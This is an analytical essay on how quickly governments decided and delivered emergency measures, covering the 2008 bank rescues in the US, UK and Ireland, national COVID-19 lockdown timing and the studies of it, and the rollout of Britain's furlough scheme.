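The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) was about three pages long. It would have let the secretary buy mortgages, and securities based on them, from American financial institutions on whatever terms he chose. He could hold up to $700 billion of them at any one time and ignore the usual laws on public contracts. No court or agency could review his decisions. He would have to report to Congress within three months of first using the power and twice a year after that. His power to buy would expire after two years, but he could keep what he had already bought.

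Critics called Paulson's proposal a blank cheque, and party leaders in the House spent the next week adding to it. On 29 September the House rejected their version by 228 votes to 205, although Paulson, Bush and both presidential candidates supported it. About 60 percent of Democrats voted for it, but only a third of Republicans did. The Dow Jones index of share prices fell 778 points that day. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, so the Senate put the rescue into a House bill on mental-health insurance, added about $150 billion of tax breaks to win over doubters, and passed it on 1 October. The House passed it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and Bush signed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act the same day.

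The decision took 15 days from the request to Congress, or 18 days from Lehman's bankruptcy. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, say it took about three weeks and credit the fall in share prices with wearing down some of the resistance. Posner and Vermeule put it at "only two weeks". These figures differ mostly because they count from different dates.

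Congress made one important improvement to the bill by widening the range of assets the Treasury could buy. Paulson's draft covered only mortgages and related assets. The final Act let the secretary buy any financial instrument whose purchase he judged necessary for stability, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman and notifying Congress. If Congress had passed the draft unchanged in one day, as Parliament did with the steel bill in 2025, the Treasury would probably have had to come back within two weeks to ask for the power it ended up using.

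### From the law to the money

Under the Act, the Treasury set up the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), originally to buy the doubtful mortgage securities that were weighing on the banks. Swagel insists that Paulson sincerely intended to do this when he proposed it, but accepts that there was a case against it. Buying a bad asset strengthens a bank only if the government pays more than the asset is worth, whereas buying newly issued shares adds to the bank's capital directly. On 14 October, 11 days after the Act became law, the Treasury offered to buy $250 billion of bank shares (Treasury Department 2008), and nine large firms said they would take $125 billion. In November, Paulson abandoned the plan to buy mortgage assets.

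Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had to report on the programme every 60 days. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008) notes that the switch followed similar moves by several foreign governments. It dates the first payments, $115 billion to eight banks, to 28 October, 25 days after the Act became law and 43 days after Lehman failed. By 25 November the Treasury had invested about $150 billion in 52 banks. GAO later counted almost $205 billion in 707 institutions by the end of 2009. The first eight banks had therefore received 56 percent of that total within 25 days of the Act, and investing the rest in the other 699 institutions took another 14 months.

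Most of the money moved quickly because a small number of recipients took a large share of it. A government can bring nine chief executives to a meeting and wire the money to their banks. GAO found that the Treasury had paid out the first $150 billion before it could check whether banks were using the money as intended or respecting the Act's limits on executive pay. The Treasury was also still hiring staff to run the programme.

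On the same day as the share offer, the government made another, possibly larger, commitment without a vote. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, jointly announced that Paulson had signed a "systemic risk exception" in existing banking law. This let the FDIC guarantee new bank debt, which Posner and Vermeule say could have exposed it to more than $1 trillion.

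Silvers (2009), a member of the panel Congress appointed to oversee TARP, was convinced that the program had helped to stop the panic and that buying shares worked better than the original plan would have. He admitted that this is very hard to prove. Four large interventions took effect within about a month, and no method can cleanly separate their effects.

### Britain's two rescues

Britain had already been through one bank run. On 14 September 2007 customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had borrowed heavily from other financial firms. Three days later Alistair Darling, the chancellor of the exchequer, promised that the government would guarantee its deposits, and the queues ended. He then spent five months looking for a private buyer. On Sunday 17 February 2008 he announced that the government would nationalise the bank. Parliament passed the Banking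 (Special Provisions) Act by Thursday 21 February, and the government took ownership the next day.

By that count, the decision took four days and delivery took one. Measured from the start of the queues, the whole response took 161 days, and the government spent nearly all of that time trying to avoid nationalisation. Darling had a legitimate reason to wait, because his promise had already ended the run.

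The law passed in those four days made the next intervention quicker. On 29 September 2008 the government used the law's powers, which had not yet expired, to break up Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, over a single weekend and without a new Act.

On 7 October the chairman of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), then one of the largest banks in the world, told Darling that the bank would run out of money within hours. The Bank of England secretly lent to RBS, as it was already doing to HBOS, another large lender, and the two loans together peaked at £61.6 billion. The public did not learn of the loans until November 2009. On the morning of 8 October the government announced that it would put up to £50 billion into banks in return for shares, and would guarantee about £250 billion of their new debt. Five days later it said that RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS would take £37 billion. Ministers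 did not need a new Act of Parliament before making either announcement.

The shares took much longer. The Treasury bought its stake in RBS on 1 December, 54 days after the announcement, and its stakes in the other two banks in mid-January 2009. The secret loans kept the banks open in the meantime. The British rescue therefore looks very fast if measured by when the central bank money arrived, but slower than the American one if measured by when the government bought shares.

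### Ireland's overnight guarantee

On 29 September 2008, the day the House of Representatives rejected the American bill, shares in Anglo Irish Bank lost almost half their value. That evening the heads of Ireland's two largest banks went to see the prime minister, Brian Cowen. He, his finance minister and officials decided overnight to guarantee the deposits and most of the debts of six Irish banks for two years. Ministers who were not there agreed by telephone. The government announced the guarantee before markets opened on 30 September. It covered about €440 billion, more than twice what the Irish economy produced in a year.

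Money flowed into the Irish banks from abroad on 30 September, when the government had only promised the guarantee. Parliament debated the necessary law through the night of 1 October, the president signed it on 2 October, and the detailed scheme followed on 20 October. Investors will act on a guarantee before it has legal force only if they are sure that the announcement really comes from the government and that parliament will approve it.

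Ireland's decision to guarantee its banks was not quite as sudden as it looked. A parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that officials had been discussing a guarantee as one option since early 2008. But they lacked an accurate picture of the banks, and wrongly believed that they were solvent and only short of cash. The US Treasury had made the same assumption about money market funds eleven days before the Irish guarantee, and had been correct.

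The Irish state eventually put about €64 billion into its banks. About €35 billion of that went to Anglo Irish and a smaller lender, Irish Nationwide, neither of which survived. In the late 2010s the state auditor estimated the net cost at around €40 billion, after counting what the state had earned or could expect from its remaining shares. In 2010 the budget deficit reached about a third of national output, and Ireland had to borrow €67.5 billion from the European Union, the International Monetary Fund and other governments.

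Most of those losses came from property loans the banks had made before the guarantee. While it lasted, the guarantee stopped the state from making the banks' lenders share the losses. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank in 2009, concluded in his official 2010 report that some broad guarantee had been unavoidable by that night. But he found it hard to defend covering existing long-term bonds and subordinated debt, whose holders had accepted extra risk for extra interest. One night was evidently enough time to decide to give a guarantee, but not to decide carefully what it should cover.

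A misleading figure from Anglo Irish Bank may have been part of the problem. In 2013 the *Irish Independent* published recordings of phone calls from September 2008. In one, an Anglo Irish executive suggested that the bank had asked the central bank for €7 billion while expecting to need more, reasoning that the state would have to keep supporting it once it had started. He denied misleading the regulators. Anglo Irish eventually cost the state about €29 billion.

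| Measure | Legal power | In place beforehand? | Decision time | Delivery time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US loan to AIG | Federal Reserve Act, section 13(3) | Yes | About 1 day | Almost immediate |
| US money market guarantee | Gold Reserve Act 1934 | Yes, on a stretched reading | 1 day | 10 days until it opened |
| US purchase of bank shares | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act 2008 | No | 15 days | 25 days to the first payment |
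| UK nationalisation of Northern Rock | Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 | No | 4 days | 1 day |
| UK purchase of bank shares | No new Act | Yes | About 1 day | 54 days for RBS, over three months for the others |
| Irish bank guarantee | Credit Institutions (Financial Support) Act 2008 | No | 3 days | Immediate effect, formal scheme 18 days after the Act |

Each decision time starts when ministers or senior officials first acted as though they faced a crisis, so the times are about as short as they can reasonably be.

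### How sudden was it?

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another, and central banks stepped in within hours. Financial markets had not fully recovered when Lehman failed 13 months later. The next table measures the American response from four possible starting points.

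| Clock starts | Days until the Act became law | Days until the first bank shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BNP Paribas freezes its funds, 9 August 2007 | 421 | 446 |
| Federal Reserve rescues the investment bank Bear Stearns, 14 March 2008 | 203 | 228 |
| Lehman fails, 15 September 2008 | 18 | 43 |
| Paulson and Bernanke ask Congress, 18 September 2008 | 15 | 40 |

The 421-day figure is unfair to the government in some ways. Central banks lent heavily throughout that period. Congress passed tax rebates in February 2008, and in July it gave the Treasury the power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind a large share of American mortgages. Most financial scares also don't end in disaster, and a government that asked for $700 billion at each one would waste a lot of money and lose credibility. Wallach (2015), in *Hard Financial Crisis Choices*, makes the related point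 that it is often hard to tell a developing crisis from an ordinary fall in the market.

Like the British officials who drafted defence regulations before 1939, the Treasury had prepared for an emergency in advance. Paulson had told his staff to prepare for a financial crisis when he arrived in 2006. By April 2008 Swagel and a colleague had written a paper, nicknamed "break the glass", which outlined a $500 billion purchase of mortgage assets and mentioned buying bank shares as an alternative. The Treasury then held the plan back for five months because, Swagel explains, Congress would act only once Paulson and Bernanke could say that the crisis was "at the doorstep", by which time it might be too late to prevent it.

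Those five months therefore count as recognition time. Some officials already saw the danger, but the legislators whose votes they needed did not see it until Lehman failed. Posner and Vermeule list a publicly observable event as the first thing that the 2008 crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had in common. Every quick decision in the table above came soon after something that ordinary people could see or that a bank could not hide, such as queues in the street or a collapsing share price.

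Even then, officials only partly recognized the crisis. On 16 September, a few hours before the AIG loan, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee met and left its rate unchanged at 2 percent. It cut the rate three weeks later, at an emergency meeting.

It is probably fair to say that governments acted within days, but only at the end of a crisis they had been handling for more than a year. The 18-day figure is evidence of how fast governments act after an unmistakable collapse, but 421 days is the better guide for a problem that only specialists can see.

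### Who acted, and what restrained them

The law professors Posner and Vermeule draw a general theory from the American case. They borrow from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist of the 1920s who later joined the Nazi party. His claim, in their words, is that legislatures and courts "come too late". They contrast their theory with a view they name after James Madison, in which the executive may act in an emergency only until Congress can meet and deliberate.

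They argue that a legislature is badly placed to act both before and after a crisis begins. Beforehand it has little reason to act, since no party or interest group is pushing for a law against a vague future danger. Once the crisis has begun, it has too many members and procedures to manage events that change by the hour. So the executive acts first, using old laws written for other purposes. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 statute on trading with the enemy, and in 2008 the Federal Reserve used a 1932 clause to take over an insurer. The executive then asks for more power, and legislators mostly grant it because they do not know enough to refuse. Courts act last and defer to what the government has already done.

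In Posner and Vermeule's summary, the executive asks to take three steps and Congress lets it take two. How much Congress wins depends on which side is more impatient, not on how fast the two sides move. A president who will take the blame for a collapse is more impatient than any one of 535 legislators, so he makes concessions even when the whole negotiation takes only a few days. After 11 September 2001 Congress took one week to authorise military force and 45 days to pass the Patriot Act, and both times it narrowed what the administration had asked for. Posner and Vermeule think that Bush pushed his legal claims less hard in 2008 because he had become unpopular, and because a bank rescue so obviously helps some people at the expense of others.

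Much of the 2008 record supports the theory. The Act expanded the Treasury's power to buy assets instead of reducing it, and it barred courts from issuing injunctions against many of the secretary's decisions. In December 2008 Congress failed to pass a rescue for the car industry, and the Treasury lent the carmakers TARP money anyway, arguing that a company with a lending arm is a financial institution. Ireland fits the theory even better, because a handful of people committed the state overnight and parliament ratified the decision within two days.

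Philip Wallach, then at the Brookings Institution, began his research thinking that the crisis had made a mockery of the rule of law, but the research largely changed his mind. He calls the American response "adhocracy", meaning that officials improvised from case to case without settled principles. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, he argues that an action can be legal without the public accepting it as legitimate, and accepted as legitimate without being legal. The money market guarantee had perhaps the weakest legal basis of any government action that year, but it worked, it took nothing from anyone with grounds to sue, and almost nobody objects to it now. Congress authorized TARP, yet it remained bitterly unpopular, partly because the Treasury used it for purposes it had not mentioned when requesting it.

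Wallach partly answers Posner and Vermeule. He agrees that officials grabbed whatever authority they could find, but he thinks they still needed the public to accept what they did. Courts, auditors and inspectors, in his view, help officials get that acceptance when people don't trust their leaders. On this view, GAO's 60-day reports slowed the Treasury down but also gave the public some reason to believe that somebody was watching the money. Posner and Vermeule also think that politics restrains the executive, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much the law contributes to that restraint.

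The legal scholar David Zaring objects to both accounts in his New Rambler review of Wallach's *To the Edge*. He does not think late-night deals, strained readings of old statutes and repeated trips to Congress look like the smooth progress of an imperial presidency. He had argued earlier, with Steven Davidoff, that the government stretched the law in 2008 but never really broke it. Posner and Vermeule replied that one-off deals under vague statutes are exactly what Schmitt predicted. Zaring also complains that Wallach's book rarely judges the worst cases, such as the money for the carmakers, and that its mix of law, votes, trust and accountability would be hard to apply to the next crisis.

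Lehman is the hardest case to interpret. Paulson and Bernanke later said that they could not legally have saved it because it lacked enough good collateral for a loan. If so, the law restrained them at the most expensive moment of the crisis. The economist Laurence Ball examined the firm's accounts in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) and concluded that it had enough collateral, and that officials let it fail partly because they feared the political reaction to another bailout. If Ball is right, politics restrained them and the law was an excuse, which is close to what Posner and Vermeule would expect.

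The courts also left the AIG rescue in place, roughly as expected. The company's former chief executive sued over the government's 79.9 percent stake. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the stake, but awarded no damages because without the rescue the shareholders would have owned a bankrupt company. Two years later an appeals court threw out the ruling, finding that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim.

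On this evidence, the weakest part of Posner and Vermeule's theory is its limited treatment of money. Paulson went to Congress because the Federal Reserve could not supply enough alone, and they suggest that doubts about the AIG loan may also have contributed. He lost a vote and the market fell, but he still did not spend the $700 billion until he had a law. A president who faced little legal restraint would not have needed to wait. The law seems to have limited large sums of public spending, but bent for nearly everything smaller or easier to describe as a loan or a guarantee.

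Wallach is pessimistic about time limits in particular. The July 2008 law allowed the Treasury to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only until the end of 2009. The Treasury decided that it only had to set the maximum amount of support by then, and it made commitments that it understood to be effectively unlimited. Wallach reasons that a deadline needs an enforcer who is both able and willing to punish a breach. Congress is rarely willing, and courts can do little even when they are. A sunset clause works well when the government will need the power again, but much less well when it can make an open-ended commitment before the deadline.

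Congress took some of the powers back. The October 2008 Act stopped the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for another money market guarantee. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited emergency loans by the Federal Reserve to programmes open to many firms, which rules out another loan like AIG's. It also required the FDIC to get Congress's approval before repeating its guarantee of bank debt, but gave it a new power to wind up large financial firms. Still, two of the fastest steps of 2008 are no longer available in the same form. Congress had to pass a law in March 2020 to make the money market guarantee possible again, and the Treasury then decided that it did not need to use it.

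## COVID-19 and the time taken to recognise an emergency

Once governments decided to act against COVID-19, most acted about as fast as the American government had in October 2008. The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, but it started 79 days after officials in Wuhan, China, reported an unexplained pneumonia. The pandemic is a better guide than the bank failures to how long governments take to recognise an emergency, because governments everywhere received roughly the same warning at the same time and some reacted much sooner than others.

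### Taiwan and the United Kingdom

The Wuhan authorities announced 27 cases on 31 December 2019. Staff at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control had already seen messages from Wuhan doctors online, and that day Taiwanese health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Chinese officials were saying they had no clear evidence that the disease passed between people, but two specialists Taiwan sent to Wuhan in mid-January came back suspecting that it did. On 20 January, the day before Taiwan confirmed its first case, it opened its Central Epidemic Command Center, which can direct other ministries.

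British officials began meeting at almost the same time. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers, discussed the virus on 22 January. Two days later, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired a meeting of Cobra, the government's emergency committee. The table counts days from 31 December.

| Step | Taiwan | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency committee or command centre starts work | Day 20 | Day 24 |
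| First confirmed case | Day 21 | Day 31 |
| First new restriction with legal force | By day 24 (ban on exporting masks) | Day 41 (power to detain people who might be infected) |
| First national order closing businesses | Day 100 (hostess bars and dance halls) | Day 81 (pubs, restaurants, gyms and others) |
| General stay-at-home order | None in 2020 | Day 86 (England) |

Britain's first restriction came only 17 days after Taiwan's. But Taiwan used the early weeks to keep infected travellers out and secure its supply of masks, and it barred arrivals from Wuhan by 26 January. Britain's February rules covered people officials already suspected of carrying the virus, and did nothing about undetected cases.

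Ministers could have ordered the March lockdown weeks earlier without asking Parliament for anything, because it rested on the same 1984 public health Act as the February rules. It is harder to say when they recognised the crisis. To use the February rules, Hancock had to declare formally that the virus was a serious and imminent threat to public health, and he did so on 10 February. Taken literally, that declaration means he had recognised the crisis by day 41, and the lockdown decision took another 45 days. But he was apparently recognising a threat from abroad, not an epidemic already growing in Britain. If recognition is dated instead to 16 March, when the government first asked everybody to avoid unnecessary contact, it took 76 days and the lockdown decision took 10.

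Taiwan's speed in 2020 owed a lot to an earlier failure. *Authoritarianism vs. democracy* (Biondo, Brosio et al., 2020) summarises Jonathan Schwartz's 2012 study of the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak, in which China coped and Taiwan did not. Schwartz distinguished routine crises, which officials can leave to people who have handled similar ones, from novel crises, which they are slow to recognise. After SARS, Taiwan strengthened its disease law and set up the command system it used in 2020, so a new coronavirus from China was closer to a routine crisis for Taiwan than for Britain. Taiwan is also an island, has close ties to China and has long doubted Chinese official statements. Comparing two countries can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

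### What the British inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the findings of the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, who heard 166 witnesses. She called the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" and found that all four failed to appreciate the scale of the threat or how urgently they had to respond. According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), her report calls February 2020 "a lost month". Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired no Cobra meetings on the virus until 2 March, and government activity slowed over the school half-term holiday.

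The UK Covid-19 Inquiry attributes part of the delay to misleading assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care, and part to a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. Outsiders shared that belief. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked Britain second of 195 countries, behind the United States. This high ranking may have slowed recognition of the emergency by giving ministers a reason to think that someone was already dealing with it.

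The data also arrived late. On 10 March SAGE thought that Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy. Three days later its minutes recorded that the figures its modellers used were five to seven days old, and that the country probably had more cases than it had thought. By then Britain was ending tests for people with mild symptoms outside hospital, which would leave officials with much less information about the epidemic. Death counts lagged even further, since people who die of the virus usually do so weeks after catching it. The New Statesman counted 195 British deaths by the evening of 20 March, when the government told pubs and restaurants to close, and 360 by 23 March, when Johnson announced the lockdown.

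The British figures were about a week out of date, though nobody had tampered with them. That delay was enough to make a wealthy country with distinguished epidemiologists misjudge its position on the epidemic curve by a fortnight or more. SAGE found the mistake because hospital admissions kept rising and doctors could report what they saw on the wards. A compromised system that understated admissions could cause a similar error, and officials would need a source outside the system to discover it.

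The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that it was already too late to avoid a lockdown when ministers first considered one. Britain brought in advisory measures on 16 March 2020, including household quarantine, and Hallett, the inquiry's chair, thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. She rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down at all, because without a lockdown the growth in infections would have cost an unacceptable number of lives. According to her report, a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes*, published by Garden Court North, a barristers' chambers acting for bereaved families, gives this as a 48 percent reduction in first-wave deaths.

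If total deaths in a wave are proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown starts, then a 48 percent reduction in deaths from locking down a week earlier means that infections grew by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.9, in the week before the lockdown. Had infections kept doubling every three days, they would have grown fivefold that week, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 80 percent of the deaths. So the estimate seems to allow for advisory measures and people's own caution having already slowed the virus considerably.

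Critics argue that people had slowed it much more than that. The figure of 23,000 matches an estimate that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021, which is probably its source. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower number. The number of lives saved could therefore be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), the statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt the Imperial model. The original allowed transmission to change direction only at selected dates, mostly those of government announcements. Wood and Wit let it change whenever the data supported a change, and found that infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that there was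 no sound basis for using the model to estimate how many people would have died under a different timetable.

If Wood and Wit are right, the case for an earlier legal order is weaker, but the case for acting earlier mostly still holds. People had changed their behaviour because of the warnings and advice of mid-March, so earlier advice would presumably have changed it sooner. The estimate also stops at 1 July. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity, and some of them might have died in a later wave, particularly as none of the four governments had a strategy for leaving lockdown. A week's delay probably caused many thousands of deaths, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it was 10,000 or 30,000.

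Slow recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Britain hesitated again in the autumn. On 21 September 2020 SAGE advised ministers to consider introducing a short lockdown immediately. Johnson announced a second lockdown for England on 31 October, and it began on 5 November, 45 days after the advice. By then everyone in government knew the virus was dangerous. Ministers disagreed about whether a lockdown's benefits justified the economic and social harm, and a faster warning system would not have resolved that disagreement.

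### Which states declared an emergency

Many countries declared a state of emergency, which lets a government temporarily suspend some normal rules or rights, instead of relying on ordinary public health law. In *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) asked why governments that faced the same virus chose differently. Using two public databases and their own searches of news and online sources, they found that 101 of 180 states had declared an emergency over the virus by 12 June 2020.

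The timing followed the calendar more than the local epidemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency on 30 January, the only formal alarm that its regulations provided for. Italy declared a state of emergency the next day, but few others did for over a month. Nearly all the declarations came between early March and early April, most of them after 11 March, when the WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under its regulations. Fifty states declared an emergency before anybody there had died of the virus. France was the clearest exception, since it waited until 22 March. (Lundgren and colleagues put French deaths by then at nearly 100, but the official count had passed 600.)

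To explain which states declared an emergency, they recorded whether each state had one in force on each day. They then fitted a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once. The main factors of interest were how many other states in the region had declared, how democratic the state was, and how well it had scored on pandemic preparedness. The model also controlled for wealth, population density, the strictness of existing measures and deaths so far.

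A state was significantly more likely to declare an emergency if many of its neighbours had. Almost all South American states declared one, while hardly any South Asian states did. Lundgren and colleagues read this as imitation, with each declaration making the next easier to justify. That is plausible, but neighbouring states also share legal traditions, trade and news, and several may have reacted separately to the same events. A count of neighbours' declarations can't fully separate these explanations.

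The paper's most robust finding is that states between full democracy and dictatorship were the most likely to declare an emergency. Dictatorships could already do most of what an emergency would allow, and in strong democracies a declaration was politically damaging. Trinidad and Tobago, which is more democratic than most of its region, declined to declare one, and its prime minister said a declaration would only give the police more power and reduce citizens' rights. Better prepared states were slightly less likely to declare an emergency, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion still lists preparedness among the things that shaped governments' decisions. The paper measured preparedness with the same index that had ranked the United States and Britain as the best prepared countries in the world, so the weak result is not surprising.

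Lundgren and colleagues found no significant link between a country's death toll and its declaration of a state of emergency. They suggest that governments acted in advance, which is probably true of many poorer countries. But a declaration is not a good measure of how fast a government responded. Britain confined people to their homes without ever declaring a state of emergency, which human rights law permits.

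### Timing lockdowns in 143 countries

Biondo and colleagues measured the response more directly, as the number of days from a country's first confirmed case to its lockdown. They took dates for 143 countries from the University of Oxford's tracker of government measures, and sorted the countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes.

They plotted the results as Kaplan–Meier survival curves, which medical researchers use to show how many patients are still alive at each point after treatment. Here a country "survives" for as long as it has not locked down. The curve starts at 1 on the day of the first case and steps down whenever a country acts, so a line that falls early belongs to a group that acted quickly. The day on which it crosses one half is the group's median delay. The height of the curve on day *t* is

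$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of countries that locked down on day $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were still being tracked and had not yet done so just before.

Suppose a group has ten countries and two of them lock down on day 20. The curve falls to 0.8. Two more countries had their first case so recently that their records stop at day 30, leaving six. If three of these lock down on day 40, the curve falls to 0.8 × (1 − 3/6), or 0.4. Leaving out the two short records from the start would give 3/8, and treating them as countries that never acted would give 5/10. The method uses the fact that those two countries had not acted by day 30.

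Full democracies were the slowest group to lock down in the first 50 days, and hybrid regimes were the quickest. The differences then narrowed, though full democracies still took the longest. Biondo and colleagues report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

They connect the curves to a computer simulation in which 500 politicians start with different opinions and move towards the views of those who think similarly. Simulated democracies took 11 to 16 steps to reach a decision, and the less democratic countries took fewer than 6. But the model gave only democracies a separate stage of debate, so it was nearly certain to make them slower. It also ranked Sweden as the fastest democracy, though Sweden never ordered a general lockdown in the spring of 2020.

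The bigger difficulty is the starting point, because a first confirmed case marks when a country found the virus, which may be long after it arrived. French doctors later retested a sample from a patient who had entered hospital on 27 December 2019, four weeks before France confirmed its first case, and found the virus. *The global viralization of policies*, which covers 172 countries, found that those with higher scores for epidemic security reported a first case sooner. Measuring from the first confirmed case can therefore make a country with good laboratories look slower to act than one that hardly tests.

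The first case may also be one traveller who infects nobody. The lockdown dates in the next table come from *Impact of the stringency of lockdown measures on covid-19*, and the outbreak dates come from *To lockdown or not to lockdown*, which puts Italy's lockdown two days later than the first paper does.

| Country | First confirmed case | Outbreak begins | Lockdown | Days from first case | Days from outbreak |
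| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 30 January | 21 February | 9 March | 39 | 17 |
| France | 24 January | 26 February | 17 March | 53 | 20 |
| Germany | 27 January | 26 February | 23 March | 56 | 26 |

France was two weeks slower than Italy by the first measure and three days slower by the second. Counting from the first case favours countries that the virus reached late. A country that found its first case on 15 March and locked down on 20 March is recorded as taking five days, though it had the same 80 days of warning as every other country.

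Studies disagree about whether democracies were slower, probably in part because they start timing at different points and count different measures. De Simone and Mourao (2021), in *What determines governments’ response time to COVID-19?*, timed restrictions on internal travel in 149 countries from both the first case and the first death. Democracy was associated with delay only when they counted from the first death. On both counts, politically stable countries were quicker and richer countries slower, and they suggest that richer countries had more to lose from closing their economies. Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, found that democracies reacted more slowly, especially the most solid ones. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) estimates that democracy led to milder and narrower measures by the tenth confirmed case, but that it didn't delay them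 and if anything brought them forward. A democracy that began early with mild measures would look fast in that analysis and slow in a study of lockdowns. The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that dictatorships recognise an emergency sooner.

### Copying, and the country hit first

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied when the mostly rich countries of the OECD adopted measures such as school closures and lockdowns. They found that other countries' policies strongly influenced a government's choice. Strong democracies were slower to start but more likely to follow nearby countries. A minister who is unsure what will work can learn from a neighbour's decision, and can point to it when defending a drastic step.

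The European dates fit this account. Italy locked down on 9 March, and Spain, Austria, France, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain all followed within 15 days, although their epidemics were at different stages. Fear of what was happening in Italian hospitals might have produced the same sequence without any copying. Governments may also all have been listening to the same adviser. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency*, collected 37,725 policy documents from 114 countries and traced which ones cited which. About 70 percent of the linked COVID-19 documents belonged to a single connected network. When they removed documents from international bodies, chiefly the WHO, the share fell to 18 percent. Government agencies rarely cited each other across borders in these documents.

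Gao and colleagues also found that the share of policy documents devoted to COVID-19 rose in step with the global count of confirmed cases, so official attention grew with the epidemic rather than ahead of it. Among the 59 countries they could compare, those that gave it more attention in the month before deaths began to mount had fewer deaths in the following month. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it held after they allowed for population, income and how late the outbreak arrived.

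If governments copied one another, the record of 2020 contains fewer independent decisions than it appears to. Twenty lockdowns in a fortnight would not show that twenty governments can each recognise a crisis quickly, because some may have needed only to see that Italy had recognised one. Imitation shortens recognition time for the followers, but it does not help the country that is hit first, or any country in a crisis that strikes everywhere on the same day.

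Italy's only example of a lockdown was China's closure of Wuhan on 23 January, and many Europeans doubted that a democracy could do the same. The Italian government declared a state of emergency on 31 January and stopped flights from China, but doctors in Lombardy did not identify the first large local outbreak until 21 February, when the virus had probably been spreading there for weeks. The declaration had given ministers emergency powers, but they did not know where the virus was spreading.

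## Delivering emergency measures after they are decided

At a press conference on 20 March 2020, the British prime minister told pubs and restaurants to close that night. The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, then promised that the state would pay most of the wages of workers whose employers kept them on. The pubs closed within hours, but employers had to wait 31 days to claim the wages because the tax authority first had to build a website to take the claims.

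Parliament did not cause that delay, since on 25 March it passed the law that let Sunak authorise the payments. A law or order can take effect only as fast as the offices, records and software that carry it out. Pandemic income support is a good test of this, because many governments tried to do much the same thing in the same weeks with very different administrative systems.

### The British furlough scheme

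Under the furlough scheme, employers could put staff on leave and claim 80 percent of their salaries from the state, up to £2,500 a month each. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), ran the scheme. British employers already reported each worker's pay to HMRC on or before every payday, so the government knew who worked for whom and what they earned. A worker qualified only if the employer had reported paying them by 19 March, the day before the announcement, so employers could not invent workers after hearing about the scheme.

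HMRC still needed a way to take claims, check them and pay them. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, reports in *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that HMRC's IT staff built the service in four weeks under an existing supplier contract. The staff told the auditors that a major project normally takes them at least 18 months. The head of HMRC, who answers to Parliament for its spending, accepted responsibility after hearing spoken advice from his officials just before the announcement, and the written advice came afterwards.

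The service opened on 20 April. HMRC processed 99.5 percent of claims within three working days, and the bank transfer could take another three, so an employer who applied on the first morning could expect the money by 28 April, 39 days after the announcement. The Treasury signed the formal direction for the payments only on 15 April, so the service opened five days after the measure gained legal force. But HMRC had done nearly all the work before the signing, so the 31 days from announcement to opening is a better measure of delivery speed.

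Once the service was running, it coped with very large numbers of claims. In the week of 11 May, HMRC received more than 2.5 million claims under the furlough scheme and its sister scheme for the self-employed. Employers claimed the furlough money and passed it on through their normal payrolls, which helped by reducing the number of claimants. By September, 1.2 million employers had claimed for 9.6 million jobs, or one claimant for every eight jobs.

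Most of the nine countries that the auditors compared with Britain got their schemes running sooner. Eight of the nine already had a scheme to adapt, such as Germany's, which tops up the pay of workers on short hours. The British Treasury had planned for the medical side of a pandemic but not the economic side. It drew on its plans for financial rescues, draft work on wage subsidies and lessons from German officials.

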